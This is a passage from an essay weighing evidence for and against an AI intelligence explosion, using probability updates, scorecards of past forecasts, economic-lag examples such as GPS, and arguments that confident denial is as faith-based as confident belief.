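| Possibility | Chance in 2024 | How likely it made such rapid progress | Chance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls below the human level | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| AI keeps improving without an explosion | 40% | 60% | 69% |
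| AI sets off an intelligence explosion | 10% | 60% | 17% |

The benchmarks have made a stall much less likely, which raises the chance of an explosion from 10% to 17%, so they are some evidence for a singularity. But improvement without an explosion is still four times as likely as an explosion. To change that ratio, we need evidence that is more likely under one of these two possibilities than the other, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

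*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 forecast AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon after. It marks AGI as "open" and both the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "pending". Most of the predictions that people can already score are about the path to AGI, and their success doesn't establish whether AGI or an intelligence explosion will follow.

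The lack of large economic effects is weak evidence in the other direction, because Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now. Newsroom America reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute told MIT Technology Review that predictions about the models have been good but predictions about their effects on society and the economy have been wrong. On this view, regulation and other bottlenecks will slow AI as they have slowed earlier technologies.

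Such delays are common. MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* gives the example of GPS. The American armed forces began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help them aim weapons, but didn't use the system for that in a war until 1991, and hardly anyone foresaw its later uses. An effect that hasn't appeared after four years may therefore still appear after ten or twenty. That is a reason to expect large effects from AI eventually, but not to expect them quickly.

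*AI 2027* sets most of its decisive events inside a company, so an intelligence explosion could be starting even if the economy showed no sign of it. This also makes the forecast hard to test. MIT Technology Review warned that companies may stop releasing their best models if those models become more valuable to them as research tools than as products. Outsiders might then be unable to check the scenario's progress and would have to take the companies' claims on trust.

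### Is confident denial any better?

Bringsjord and Bringsjord's test also applies to the opposite belief. The claim that there will be *no* singularity within a century is also weighty, and nobody has observed the coming century or proved the claim. By their classification, a person who was certain of it would be a fideist too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L*, criticises two "churches", one that believes in the singularity and another that is sure there are things computers can never do.

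Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) claimed that belief in even "mildly human-like AI" required "considerable delusion", on the grounds that spreadsheets and databases have no minds. That is true of spreadsheets and databases, but it has little to do with what other kinds of program might do. By 2025, GPT-4.5 was passing for human in conversation.

Some philosophers deny that a machine could ever be intelligent because they consider intelligence inherently biological. No achievement could refute this view, since they can always say that the machine isn't *really* intelligent. But the view gives us no reason to expect AI to stop improving. A program that designed better programs could set off runaway growth whether or not it was intelligent.

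Sceptics can fairly reply that the two sides don't bear an equal burden of proof. A singularity would be extraordinary, and most predicted revolutions never happen, so it makes sense to start with a low probability, though not zero. Someone who starts at 1%, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't, should move to about 9%. No evidence can move a sceptic who starts at zero, which makes that position as fixed as the faith of a believer who explains away every failed date.

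Someone who doesn't know whether a singularity is coming can decline to forecast it without relying on faith, but can't also be sure that it won't happen. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years because he doubts that anyone can predict further ahead, and the philosopher Margaret Boden is wary of long-term predictions in general.
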